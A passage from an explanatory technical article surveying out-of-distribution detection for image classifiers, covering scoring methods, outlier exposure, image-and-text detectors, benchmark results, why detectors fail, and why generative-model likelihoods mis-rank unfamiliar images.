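The Mahalanobis method ranks last in every column where it appears with other methods. But in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on eight networks, most of them newer, and a revised Mahalanobis score had the lowest FPR95 on six. The revision scales every feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances. A ranking of scores on one network is therefore weak evidence of how they will rank on another.

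### Training with example outliers

All of these scores work with a network that has already been through ordinary training. Outlier exposure changes the training. Engineers collect images that belong to none of the classes and, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes, train the network to give them equal softmax shares. One way to do this is to add a penalty for each outlier:

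penalty = −(log p_1 + … + log p_K) / K.

If the network assigns a truck image shares of 0.936 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for horse, the penalty is 2.4. The minimum penalty is 1.1, when each class gets one third. Training on many such images makes the network spread its shares more evenly for them, so softmax confidence becomes a better detector.

Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to energy. Their penalty is

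(max(0, E(x) − m_in))² for a familiar image and (max(0, m_out − E(x)))² for an outlier.

Here m_in and m_out are energy levels that the engineer chooses. With m_in = −10 and m_out = −5, a familiar image at −7 gets a penalty of 9, and an outlier at −6 gets a penalty of 1. Training therefore pushes familiar images below −10 and outliers above −5, which leaves a gap where the threshold can be set.

Liu and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, and removed everything that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell to 8.5 percent with outlier exposure and 3.3 percent with the energy penalty. These are large improvements, but what the detector treats as familiar now depends partly on which outliers somebody collected, and a new kind of input may resemble the training images more than it resembles those outliers. Researchers are still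 working on the method. *AOE* (2026), for example, adjusts the labels that outliers receive during training.

### Detectors that compare images with words

Image-and-text models let engineers describe unfamiliar inputs in words. CLIP, the best-known one, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It turns an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into vectors x and t in the same space, and their cosine similarity, cos(x, t), measures how well the image and phrase match. Engineers can therefore build a classifier from a list of class names without further training.

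A simple detector called MCM divides the similarities by 0.01, applies softmax over the class names and uses the largest share as its score. This is the maximum softmax probability again, so a truck still has to be compared with cats, dogs and horses alone. NegLabel adds a second list of names that are not among the classes, which researchers call negative labels. Its score is the share of the total match that falls on the known classes:

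s(x) = A / (A + B),

where A is the sum of exp(cos(x, t) / 0.01) over the class names, and B is the same sum over the negative labels.

Suppose a photograph of a truck has similarities of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 with "cat", "dog" and "horse". MCM gives "cat" 67 percent. If the list of negative labels contains "truck", with a similarity of 0.25, the NegLabel score is 1 percent and the detector flags the photograph. If the only negative label is "fern", with a similarity of 0.15, the score is 99.6 percent. NegLabel treats an input as familiar if it matches the known classes better than it matches any negative label, so a truck can look familiar if the list has no label close to "truck".

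NegLabel draws its list from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and keeps the words least similar to the class names. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) pointed out that CLIP learned to compare images with words, whereas NegLabel selects its words by comparing them with other words. Their method, InterNeg, instead compares candidate words with images of the known classes. While running, it also converts images it scores as very unfamiliar into new entries for the list, so an image's score can depend on which images came before it.

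Other detectors examine the parts of an object. An unfamiliar object may resemble a familiar one overall but differ in its surface, as a bucket differs from a basket, or it may have familiar parts in a different arrangement, as a cup does. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores both the appearance of the parts and how they fit together. The paper reports that this method reduced the false positive rate by about 55 percent on CUB, a dataset of bird species.

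### Near and far

Researchers call outside data near if it resembles the familiar data in some way and far if it is clearly different. OpenOOD, the most widely used benchmark, fixes both groups in advance so that results from different papers can be compared. According to *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), the near group for ImageNet consists of SSB-hard and NINCO, two sets of images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The far group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

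Near data is usually harder to detect, but "near" and "far" describe what people consider similar, which may not match how a network represents the data. *AOE* reports that, for CIFAR-100, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 80.3 percent on the near data and only 77.8 percent on the far data, which includes handwritten digits and house numbers.

Newer benchmarks go beyond everyday photographs. OpenMIBOOD uses medical images and ICONIC-444 uses industrial ones. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) combines them with OpenOOD and adds an "extreme" group in which, for example, a network trained on CIFAR-100 receives tissue images. Researchers had developed and tuned most detectors on everyday photographs, so the paper searched for new settings on each benchmark for every method that needed them.

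### Where the benchmarks stand

The following results from 2026 all use ImageNet as the familiar data. The first row is the 2016 baseline. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the energy score by a factor based on how strongly the network's feature detectors respond to the image, and combines this with ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values.

| Outside data | Method and network | AUROC | FPR95 |
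|---|---|---|---|
| Four common datasets | Maximum softmax probability, ResNet-50 | 82.8% | 64.8% |
| Four common datasets | Catalyst with ReAct, ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 17.0% |
| iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | InterNeg, CLIP | 97.4% | 14.0% |
| OpenOOD, far | InterNeg, CLIP | 96.7% | 17.0% |
| OpenOOD, near | InterNeg, CLIP | 82.2% | 65.4% |
| NINCO | Best of 21 detectors, EVA02 | 96.7% | 16.9% |
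| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Best of 21 detectors, EVA02 | 84.2% | 65.0% |

Detectors have improved greatly on far data since 2016, but InterNeg still misses almost two thirds of the outside images in OpenOOD's near data. Catalyst has the same limit, and was only marginally better than earlier methods when Hassan and colleagues used it to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

The EVA02 figures are somewhat inflated, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each dataset after seeing the results. They did the same for Fi-ImageNet-1k, though, so that choice can't explain why this dataset is so much harder. It consists of 655 images from ImageNet's test material that show none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but is labeled "electric ray" in ImageNet. Since these images went through the same collection process as the rest, a detector can't rely on differences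 in photographic style between two datasets.

The dataset also provides a direct test of negative labels. With words from WordNet, NegLabel had an average FPR95 of 74.6 percent over eight image-and-text models. When a language model listed close relatives of every ImageNet class instead, the average fell to 58.6 percent. With the correct names of the outside objects, it was 13.8 percent. The models could mostly tell the images apart when given the right names, but in real use nobody has a list of everything that might turn up.

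Most alarms can be false even when FPR95 is low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and FPR95 is 17 percent. The detector catches 83 of the OOD inputs, but it also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 familiar ones, which is 495. Only about one alarm in seven is for an OOD input. AUROC and FPR95 don't reflect this because neither depends on how common OOD inputs are.

### Who decides what counts as outside

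In all of these tests, the designer chooses what counts as outside. Rozumnyi and colleagues remark that designers of ImageNet benchmarks "often arbitrarily" define the outside labels. Smith had a similar worry about simulated missile attacks. Even papers that follow OpenOOD don't always choose the same outside data. *CORE* puts the ImageNet-O dataset in the near group, while *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* does not use that dataset.

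Whether to flag covariate shift is a harder choice. OpenOOD's full-spectrum version counts altered and redrawn images of ImageNet classes as familiar, so flagging a drawing of a dog is a mistake. This is reasonable if the classifier can still recognize the dog, but an engineer who wants to know when a camera has changed might want such images flagged.

The boundary is even less clear for networks with broad earlier training. EVA02 learned from the larger ImageNet-21k before engineers adapted it to the 1,000 classes, and some benchmarks take their outside images from ImageNet-21k too. Such an image lies outside the final label list, but the network may have trained on its class. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 image-and-text models on about 30,000 images of unusual concepts. It counted a concept as recognized if the match between the image and its name exceeded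 a threshold set for each model. Recognition rates ranged from 1.3 to 79.8 percent across the models, so the same image can be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another.

Designers also affect the results when they tune detectors on outside images. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a simple detector to half of the images in an outside dataset and tested it on the other half. On ImageNet, its AUROC averaged 98.9 percent. When they fitted it to other outside datasets and tested it on one it had never seen, the average fell to 91.7 percent. On CIFAR-100, the same change lowered AUROC from 94.5 to 74.7 percent, below the 80.8 percent of a score not fitted to any outside images. They conclude that most of the apparent gain came from learning to recognize the particular dataset. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation data, as many researchers do, caused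 no such inflation.

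## Why do detectors pass inputs they should stop and stop inputs the system gets right?

Most detectors use numbers the classifier has already computed. If those numbers are the same for a familiar object and an unfamiliar one, no score computed from them can tell the two apart. Li and colleagues built small examples in which this happens, then looked for the same failures in large networks.

### Features that leave out the difference

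In the simplest example, Li and colleagues used a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs as airplanes, cats or trucks, and it got 95 percent of its test photographs right. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs' feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of only 53.7 percent, barely better than guessing.

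Anyone can tell these dogs from cats, so the photographs contain the necessary information. The network lost it because training didn't require it. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) explains this by counting bits. Naming one of K classes takes only log₂ K bits, rounded up, so two bits are enough for airplanes, cats and trucks, and ten are enough for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Fur and four legs distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck, but a dog has both, so these features can't distinguish it from a cat. Real networks keep much more than the minimum, or detectors would hardly work at all, but nothing in ordinary training makes them keep the information a detector will need.

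Li and colleagues used an "oracle" detector to estimate how much of the information needed to tell familiar images from outside ones is missing from larger networks' features. They paired each of four networks trained on ImageNet with each of three outside datasets. For each pair, they fitted a linear classifier to the features of familiar and outside images, then tested it on further images from both sources. The oracle learned from labeled images from the outside dataset, which a real detector never has. On the harder datasets, it still confused many familiar and outside images.

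Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC an irreducible error, which is a little too strong. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it draws a flat boundary through the feature space, and a curved boundary might separate some of the images it confuses. The network's earlier layers may also retain details that the last layer has lost. The oracle gives a good estimate of how little information the final features contain, but it does not set a strict limit on how well a detector can do.

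Garrepalli had proposed a similar oracle three years earlier and added another test, in which the network itself also trains on images of the new classes. If this network separates them from the known classes, the images contained enough information and ordinary training discarded it. If it fails, either the network is unsuitable or the input never contained the information, as with the road sensor and the bicycle. Garrepalli applied both tests to several leading methods and concluded that both the features and the scoring formulas needed improvement.

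### Features that get in the way

A distance score can miss an unfamiliar input even when the features distinguish it from familiar ones. The Mahalanobis score adds up deviations in every direction of the feature space, and most directions are unrelated to what makes a particular input unfamiliar.

Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a familiar image from its class mean is then about 100, give or take 14. An unfamiliar image that deviates by 5 in one feature and is otherwise ordinary has a squared distance of about 125, which some familiar images also reach by chance. If the detector used only ten features, including the deviating one, familiar images would have a squared distance of about 10, give or take 4.5, and an extra 25 would stand out.

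Li and colleagues measured this effect with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They applied it to familiar and outside images together and kept the number of directions that gave the best AUROC. The Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, a newer kind of network, this accounted for nearly all of the difference between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

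Choosing the directions requires the outside images. In one network, the 32 directions that worked best for one outside dataset made detection worse on two others. Refined versions of the Mahalanobis score are meant to find the relevant directions from familiar images alone, but they brought little or no improvement on vision transformers. An engineer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive has to weigh many directions at once, so some of those inputs will pass.

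### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on logits also fail because a familiar image can leave the network very uncertain about which label to assign. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects from the list of classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories outside the 1,000 classes. The scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 60 percent. A detector that uses these scores will stop many ordinary photographs just because more than one label fits.

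The network can also be confident about an unfamiliar image. A small network trained only on automobiles and trucks was as confident about dogs, which it labeled "truck", as it was about real trucks. In networks trained on all of ImageNet, every logit score performed about as well as chance on the "striped" images from the Textures dataset. However, *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found that about 20 percent of Textures overlaps with ImageNet's classes, so some of the striped images may show familiar objects, and confidence about those would be justified.

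Li and colleagues ran a wider test that does not depend on stripes. Over 14 networks and three outside datasets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5 percent, and the maximum logit, entropy and energy also averaged more than 60 percent, so on average each score passed most of the outside images as familiar.

The same thing happened with text. BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset, was 96.3 percent accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When Li and colleagues gave it sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, 95 to 96 percent passed as familiar. A score that ignored its input would also let 95 percent pass. For a third dataset, adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the paper reports 83 to 88 percent in its table but more than 92 percent in its main text.

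Whether the SNLI result is a failure depends on what the detector is for. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART may classify many of the captions correctly. If so, passing them does no harm, even though the detector did not flag them as coming from a different dataset.

### Combining scores and training on outliers

Distances and logits have different weaknesses, but combining them has not consistently improved detection. Li and colleagues tested a method they called Hybrid-Add, which sums a normalized Mahalanobis score and a normalized maximum softmax probability. It improved detection for some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage over its two component scores on ImageNet-OOD or on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals. ViM, a more elaborate combination, was also inconsistent. We would expect this if some errors come from the features, because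 the logits are computed from those same features and cannot restore information the features lack.

Outlier exposure changes the features because it trains the network on images from outside its classes. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure. The second network detected new classes better in most tests. The exception was handwritten digits, probably because they look different from the natural photographs used as outliers.

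Outlier exposure made the network better at detecting unfamiliar objects but worse at recognizing familiar ones. Li and colleagues also tested both networks on familiar objects under covariate shift, including images from other collections and images altered by blur, noise, fog or compression. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10 percent, and it also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. The training penalizes confidence on a broad range of unusual pictures, and a blurred cat is an unusual picture that the network might otherwise have recognized.

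Another repair gives the classifier an extra class called "other". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but it often failed to put hamsters and mice there. Those were more similar to the known classes than to the examples of "other". (A language model rated the similarities by comparing class names, so "mouse" may have seemed close to "keyboard" partly because of computer mice.) The network learns to recognize the extra class by what its examples have in common, so it can miss a hamster, which has little in common with cups and skyscrapers.

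### Why more data can make disagreement less useful

Ensembles seem to avoid these problems because their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. Rearranging the disagreement formula from the previous section gives

H(average shares) = average H + disagreement.

The left side is the total uncertainty of the ensemble's averaged answer. On the right, the average H reflects ambiguity common to all the networks, and the disagreement between them is the epistemic uncertainty.

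Suppose five networks have each learned to tell cats from dogs from a few hundred photographs. Given a truck, three of them assign 99 percent to "cat" and two assign 99 percent to "dog". The disagreement is 0.62, almost the highest possible value with two classes, and the detector flags the truck. If the five networks are then trained on a million photographs of cats and dogs, they converge on nearly the same rule, and all five assign the truck 99 percent "cat". The disagreement drops to zero, so the detector passes the truck. The extra photographs added no information about trucks. They only settled how to tell cats from dogs, which was all the networks had disagreed about.

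Li and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty is different from unfamiliarity. To illustrate this, they trained the last layer of a network to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the range of weights that would fit the data about equally well. As the number of training examples grew, this range narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary network.

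The argument has a gap, because a detector only needs to rank inputs. If disagreement shrinks in the same proportion for every input, the ranking stays the same and engineers can lower the threshold. For example, when a straight line through the origin is fitted to n data points, the uncertainty of its value at a distance x from the origin is proportional to x/√n, so going from 100 to 10,000 points reduces the uncertainty tenfold everywhere. A detector based on disagreement alone would rank inputs as well as before, but it would amount to a distance score, with the weakness that distance scores showed on dogs and cats.

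Li and colleagues appear to have scored inputs by the confidence of the averaged answer, which corresponds to the total uncertainty on the left side of the equation. That total includes ordinary ambiguity, which does not shrink with more training data as the disagreement does. A photograph showing both a cat and a dog keeps a total uncertainty of 0.69 however large the training set is, while the truck's total falls from 0.67 to 0.06. The objection is therefore stronger against detectors that use an ensemble's overall confidence than against those that isolate the disagreement.

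### What larger networks improve

Li and colleagues found that larger networks with broader training helped more consistently than the other repairs they examined. The figures below are for the maximum softmax probability, with ImageNet as the familiar data. DINOv2 is a family of networks that were trained on a very large collection of images before being adapted to ImageNet's labels.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD: FPR95 | Textures: FPR95 |
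|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 55.1% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56.2% | 48.0% |

A network trained on broader data computes more features, and some of them happen to distinguish classes outside its label list. The oracle improved with network size too, but slowly. Even with the largest network, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect. The best of six practical detectors always did worse than the oracle, and much of the difference again came from irrelevant features.

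Li and colleagues also compared 54 networks and found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally better at detection. Above about 75 percent accuracy, the correlation weakened and the training data mattered more. Some of the best networks had been trained on ImageNet-21k, which also supplied the images in ImageNet-OOD. Their AUROC rose sharply although their accuracy barely changed, probably because their training data had included the classes that were supposed to be unfamiliar. The improvement is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the detector would recognize kinds of input absent from the training data.

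### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why such simple scores work as well as they do. Under this hypothesis, detectors based on logits mainly detect that familiar features are absent and do not detect new features.

A logit is a weighted sum of features. In a network trained to recognize cats, some features respond to fur, whiskers or pointed ears, and these have large positive weights for "cat". A photograph of a bridge triggers few of them, so all of the logits stay low. The detector flags the photograph because of the low logits, even though nothing in the network has responded to the bridge itself.

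Dietterich and Guyer supported this by counting strongly activated features in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Photographs from known classes produced about ten on average, and photographs from new classes about six. In another experiment, they blurred the objects in photographs to find which features depended on the object rather than the background. When the network received objects of new classes, weaker responses from these features accounted for almost all of the variation in the highest logit.

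The hypothesis predicts both kinds of error. If a bush hides half of a cat, familiar features disappear and the detector raises a false alarm. If a cat sits next to an unknown machine, the cat supplies all the familiar features and the detector misses the machine. The dogs that Li and colleagues showed their three-class network also fit the hypothesis, because a dog has most of the features that the network had learned for cats. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for this tendency to mistake new categories for known ones they closely resemble, with high confidence.

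Part of the evidence may not carry over to other networks. If unfamiliar objects activate fewer features, their feature vectors should be shorter, and several researchers have found that they are. But PostMax, a successful recent detector, divides the highest logit by the length of the feature vector, based on the observation that unfamiliar images have longer vectors. Rabinowitz and colleagues reviewed both sets of findings and saw no consistent pattern, since the lengths differ from class to class and from network to network.

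### Looking for features that should not be there

Rabinowitz and colleagues accept the familiarity hypothesis as a description of existing detectors and propose a cause, which they call the attenuation hypothesis. Features that matter only for other classes should not affect a class's score, so training gives them weights near zero for that class. These small weights help the network classify known objects, but they also suppress signs that an object is new.

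Suppose a network has features for fur, ears and wheels, and the weights for "cat" are 1, 1 and 0. A typical cat has feature values of 5, 4 and 0, which gives a logit of 5 + 4 + 0 = 9. A furry toy on wheels might have values of 5, 4 and 8, but its logit for "cat" would also be 9 because wheels have a weight of zero. A detector that used the features before weighting would pick up the wheels.

COSTARR, the method that Rabinowitz and colleagues built on this idea, uses the features both before and after weighting. It joins them into one long vector C and compares this with the average vector μ for the class that has the highest logit. The score is

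s(x) = λ × (1 + cos(C, μ)) / 2,

where λ is the highest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For the typical cat, C is (5, 4, 0, 5, 4, 0). If this is also the class average, the cosine is 1, and with λ = 0.9 the score is 0.90. For the toy, C is (5, 4, 8, 5, 4, 0), the cosine is 0.75 and the score is 0.79. In one real ImageNet class, the average logits of known and unknown images were close, at 8.96 and 8.14. Their average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37.

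Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the method as an engineer might use it. They chose the threshold with one set of unknown images and then applied it to others. They counted how often the system labeled a known image correctly or rejected an unknown one. These are the results with NINCO as the unknown images:

| Network | Maximum softmax probability | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
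| ConvNeXt-L | 70.7% | 71.4% | 74.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 73.4% | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| ViT-H | 73.7% | 74.9% | 78.0% |
| Hiera-H | 74.4% | 75.8% | 78.8% |

COSTARR did best with all five networks, and also on three other sets of unknown images. Its lead over the best competing method was consistent but modest, ranging from 0.1 to 5.3 points. Even the best combination in the table handles about one image in five incorrectly, though some of these errors are ordinary misclassifications of known objects.

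The evidence for the attenuation hypothesis itself is less uniform. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested versions of COSTARR that used only the weighted features or only the unweighted ones, and measured the area under a curve that plots correct classification of known images against acceptance of unknown ones. With ResNet-50 and NINCO, the weighted features alone scored 36.5 percent, the unweighted features 68.1 and the full method 69.9. But the reduced versions also chose the class differently, so poor classification may explain part of the 36.5 percent score. With Hiera-H, the three scores were 80.7, 80.9 and 81.2, so the information that the weights suppress seems to have made little difference in that network.

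Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, had already tried to look for new features more directly. They used a B-cos network, whose whole computation for a given image reduces to a single linear transformation that shows which parts of the image contributed to the output. If the transformation matches the image poorly, much of the image did not contribute, and the method treats this as a sign of novelty. The detector adds its measure of this match to a nearest-neighbor distance.

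According to Sivaprasad and Fritz, the addition reduced the number of missed anomalies by up to 40 percent on difficult benchmarks, but the average gain was small. AUROC averages 94.6 percent over the eight datasets in their main table, compared with 93.9 percent for the strongest earlier method, although they claim a lead of more than 2.5 percent in the text. The B-cos comparison has an advantage over COSTARR because it can use the image itself, while COSTARR can detect wheels only if some feature in the final layer responds to them.

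### Unfamiliar and wrong are different things

COSTARR, a method by Rabinowitz and colleagues, makes the system more likely to reject a known object when the network mislabels it. The method compares the object with the average of the wrong class, which lowers the score. This rejection counts as a false alarm in a test of novelty, but Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that it may be welcome in practice because the system has withheld a wrong answer.

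An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the classifier's answer to it can be right or wrong. Each combination occurs. Here are examples for the classifier that knows cats, dogs and horses:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A clear photograph of a cat, labeled "cat" | A cat with its face hidden, labeled "dog" |
| Unfamiliar input | A cat photographed with a new camera, labeled "cat" | A truck, labeled "cat" |

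A perfect novelty detector would stop everything in the bottom row, and a perfect failure detector would stop everything in the right-hand column. Both would pass the clear photograph and stop the truck, but only the failure detector would stop the hidden face, and only the novelty detector would stop the new camera.

In the lecture course *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) lists four situations that can cause a classifier to make errors. The input may be ambiguous, it may lie in a region where the training labels were unreliable, it may resemble few training examples, or it may belong to a class missing from training. Ambiguity and unreliable labels cause errors on familiar inputs, so a novelty detector does not protect against them.

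Even a perfect novelty detector can miss many errors and stop many correct answers. Suppose a classifier receives 900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones. It mislabels 45 of the familiar images. Of the unfamiliar images, 70 show known animals photographed with a new camera, and it mislabels 7 of these. The other 30 show trucks and other new objects, and it mislabels all of them. The detector flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar images. It catches 37 of the 82 errors but also stops 63 images that the classifier labeled correctly. The 45 errors it misses leave an error rate of 5 percent among the 900 answered images.

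Suppose another score is mediocre at recognizing novelty, but the 100 images it ranks lowest include 60 of the 82 errors. If the system declines those images instead, it still answers 900, and only 22 of its answers are wrong, or 2.4 percent. The first detector has a perfect AUROC for novelty, but the second prevents more wrong answers. The right measure depends on whether the engineer wants to learn that something has changed or to avoid wrong answers.

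Garrepalli notes that detectors generally struggle to distinguish new classes from known objects that the classifier gets wrong, because both produce low confidence. This is a nuisance for someone collecting new species but fairly harmless for someone who only wants to withhold bad answers.

Li and colleagues argue that flagging covariate shift is often the wrong aim. Engineers usually want a classifier to cope with noisy photographs or images from another hospital, so they design networks whose output changes as little as possible in such cases. A detector that relies on the same output to notice the change works against that design, because the better the network handles a new camera, the less its confidence will reveal that the camera is new.

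*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) proposes a benchmark in which a vision system has to detect novelty, identify its kind and then adapt to it, because new imaging conditions and new object classes require different fixes. The paper's baseline system had some success using existing methods but left substantial room for improvement.

### A test on cancer scans

*CURE-OOD*, a benchmark built from CT scans of 2,366 people with head and neck cancer, makes it possible to compare novelty and harm on medical data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used the scans to predict four outcomes: overall survival, and survival without the cancer returning at its original site, in the surrounding region or elsewhere in the body. For each outcome, they trained separate networks on scans with one range of a scanner setting and tested them on scans with another. The settings were pixel spacing, exposure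 time, slice thickness and the current in the X-ray tube. This gave 16 combinations of outcome and shift, each with 100 familiar test scans and 100 shifted ones.

The measure of accuracy was the C-index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs for which the network correctly predicts who will have the event first, with 0.5 being chance. The C-index fell in all 16 combinations, by 0.001 to 0.299.

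Standard detectors did poorly, and some ranked the scans in the wrong order. For overall survival, the energy score had an average AUROC of 41 percent, so shifted scans tended to score as more familiar than ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what the logits mean. A high logit in an ordinary classifier is evidence for a class, but the logits in this kind of survival model describe risk over time. Training pushes them toward negative values in the early periods, when most patients are still well. Shifted scans produced logits closer to zero, which resulted in energy scores that indicate familiarity.

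Zhao and colleagues therefore added their own score, HazardDev. The hazard is the predicted risk of an event in each period for a patient who has reached that period without one. HazardDev adds up the differences between a patient's hazards and the average hazards in the training data. Its average AUROC was between 56 and 59 percent for the four outcomes, which was the best of the methods they compared but still weak. It is also a flawed measure of novelty because it keeps the sign of each difference. A patient with an ordinary scan and a very poor prognosis gets a high score, while one with an unusually good prognosis gets a low score.

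Four of the combinations show how loosely detection and harm were connected:

| Outcome and changed setting | Loss of C-index | HazardDev: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Return elsewhere in the body, exposure time | 0.299 | 64.6% |
| Return at the original site, exposure time | 0.046 | 64.6% |
| Return in the region, slice thickness | 0.163 | 52.3% |
| Overall survival, slice thickness | 0.001 | 54.2% |

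The two changes in exposure time were equally easy to detect, but one reduced accuracy more than six times as much as the other. The two changes in slice thickness were both nearly undetectable, but one was harmless and the other reduced the network's predictions from useful to little better than chance. Over all 16 combinations, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.258 between HazardDev's detection performance and the loss of accuracy, and a rank correlation of 0.050. The relation was also weak for the two other detectors they examined.

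These correlations are uncertain because, with only 16 points, a standard 95 percent interval around 0.258 runs from about −0.27 to 0.67, which includes both no relation and a fairly strong one. The individual losses are also noisy. Cancer returned in the region in only 134 of the 2,366 patients, so a typical test set of 100 would contain about six such cases, and a C-index based on six events can change a lot by chance. The detectors were also so weak that they were unlikely to track anything.

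The data are still reason enough not to use a detection score as a measure of risk. A hospital could not infer how much worse its predictions had become from seeing HazardDev separate its new scans from the old ones, or infer that they were still good from seeing no separation. The correlations also compare whole groups of scans, but a doctor deciding which predictions to check needs to know whether the patients with high scores within one group are the ones with bad predictions. Finding out requires following the patients until their outcomes are known.

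## Would a perfect model of the training data be enough?

Most of the detectors described so far compute their scores from a classifier, which isn't trained to keep the information a detector needs. An obvious alternative is to model the training inputs directly. A generative model estimates p(x), the training distribution, and the system declines any input for which the estimate is low. Christopher Bishop suggested this in 1994. Where p(x) is low, the classifier has probably seen few examples, so its answers there deserve little trust.

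For inputs made of continuous measurements, p(x) is a density, or probability per unit of length, area or volume. A narrow region can have a high density and still contain little probability. If the density is 10 over an interval of width 0.001, only one input in 100 falls there. An input's likelihood is the density that a trained generative model assigns to it.

### House numbers that score as more familiar than the training images

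Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea mainly with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow uses reversible steps to turn an image into numbers that follow a simple known distribution, so it can compute the image's likelihood exactly. They trained Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They repeated the test with small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

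| Training images | New images of the same kind | Outside images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) |

In both cases, the outside images had the higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a difference of about 1.07 bits per number adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. On average, Glow's density was higher for a house-number image than for a CIFAR-10 image by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300.

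The whole range of scores for house numbers was shifted upward, so a few odd images did not cause this. The same thing happened with flows trained on faces or ImageNet, and with two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder (VAE). *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports the same effect for a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021), using likelihood to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN gave an AUROC of 8 percent, far worse than guessing.

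Reversing the rule to flag high likelihoods doesn't fix this. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, CIFAR-10 images did not get higher likelihoods than the house numbers, so the reversed rule would fail there.

### Explanations for the reversal

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to simple statistics. House numbers have roughly the same average colors as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so in their words SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a simplified version of Glow, they derived an approximation for the difference in average log-likelihood, SVHN minus CIFAR-10:

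(12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / (2σ²).

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are how much the variance in CIFAR-10 exceeds that in SVHN for the three color channels. The a's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the simple distribution at the end of the flow. Since squares are never negative, the house numbers get the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. The approximation is crude, but it led to the correct prediction that moving all pixel values toward middle gray, which reduces their variance, would raise the likelihood of both datasets. In the ordinary version of Glow, images of a single color had the highest likelihood of all.

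Other researchers attribute the reversal to the simplicity of the outside images. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports that likelihood correlates strongly with how much a simple compression program can shrink an image. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds that simple images can occupy a region with fewer dimensions than the training images do. The density there can be very high even though the region contains almost no probability, as with the narrow interval above. This would also explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't generate images of house numbers.

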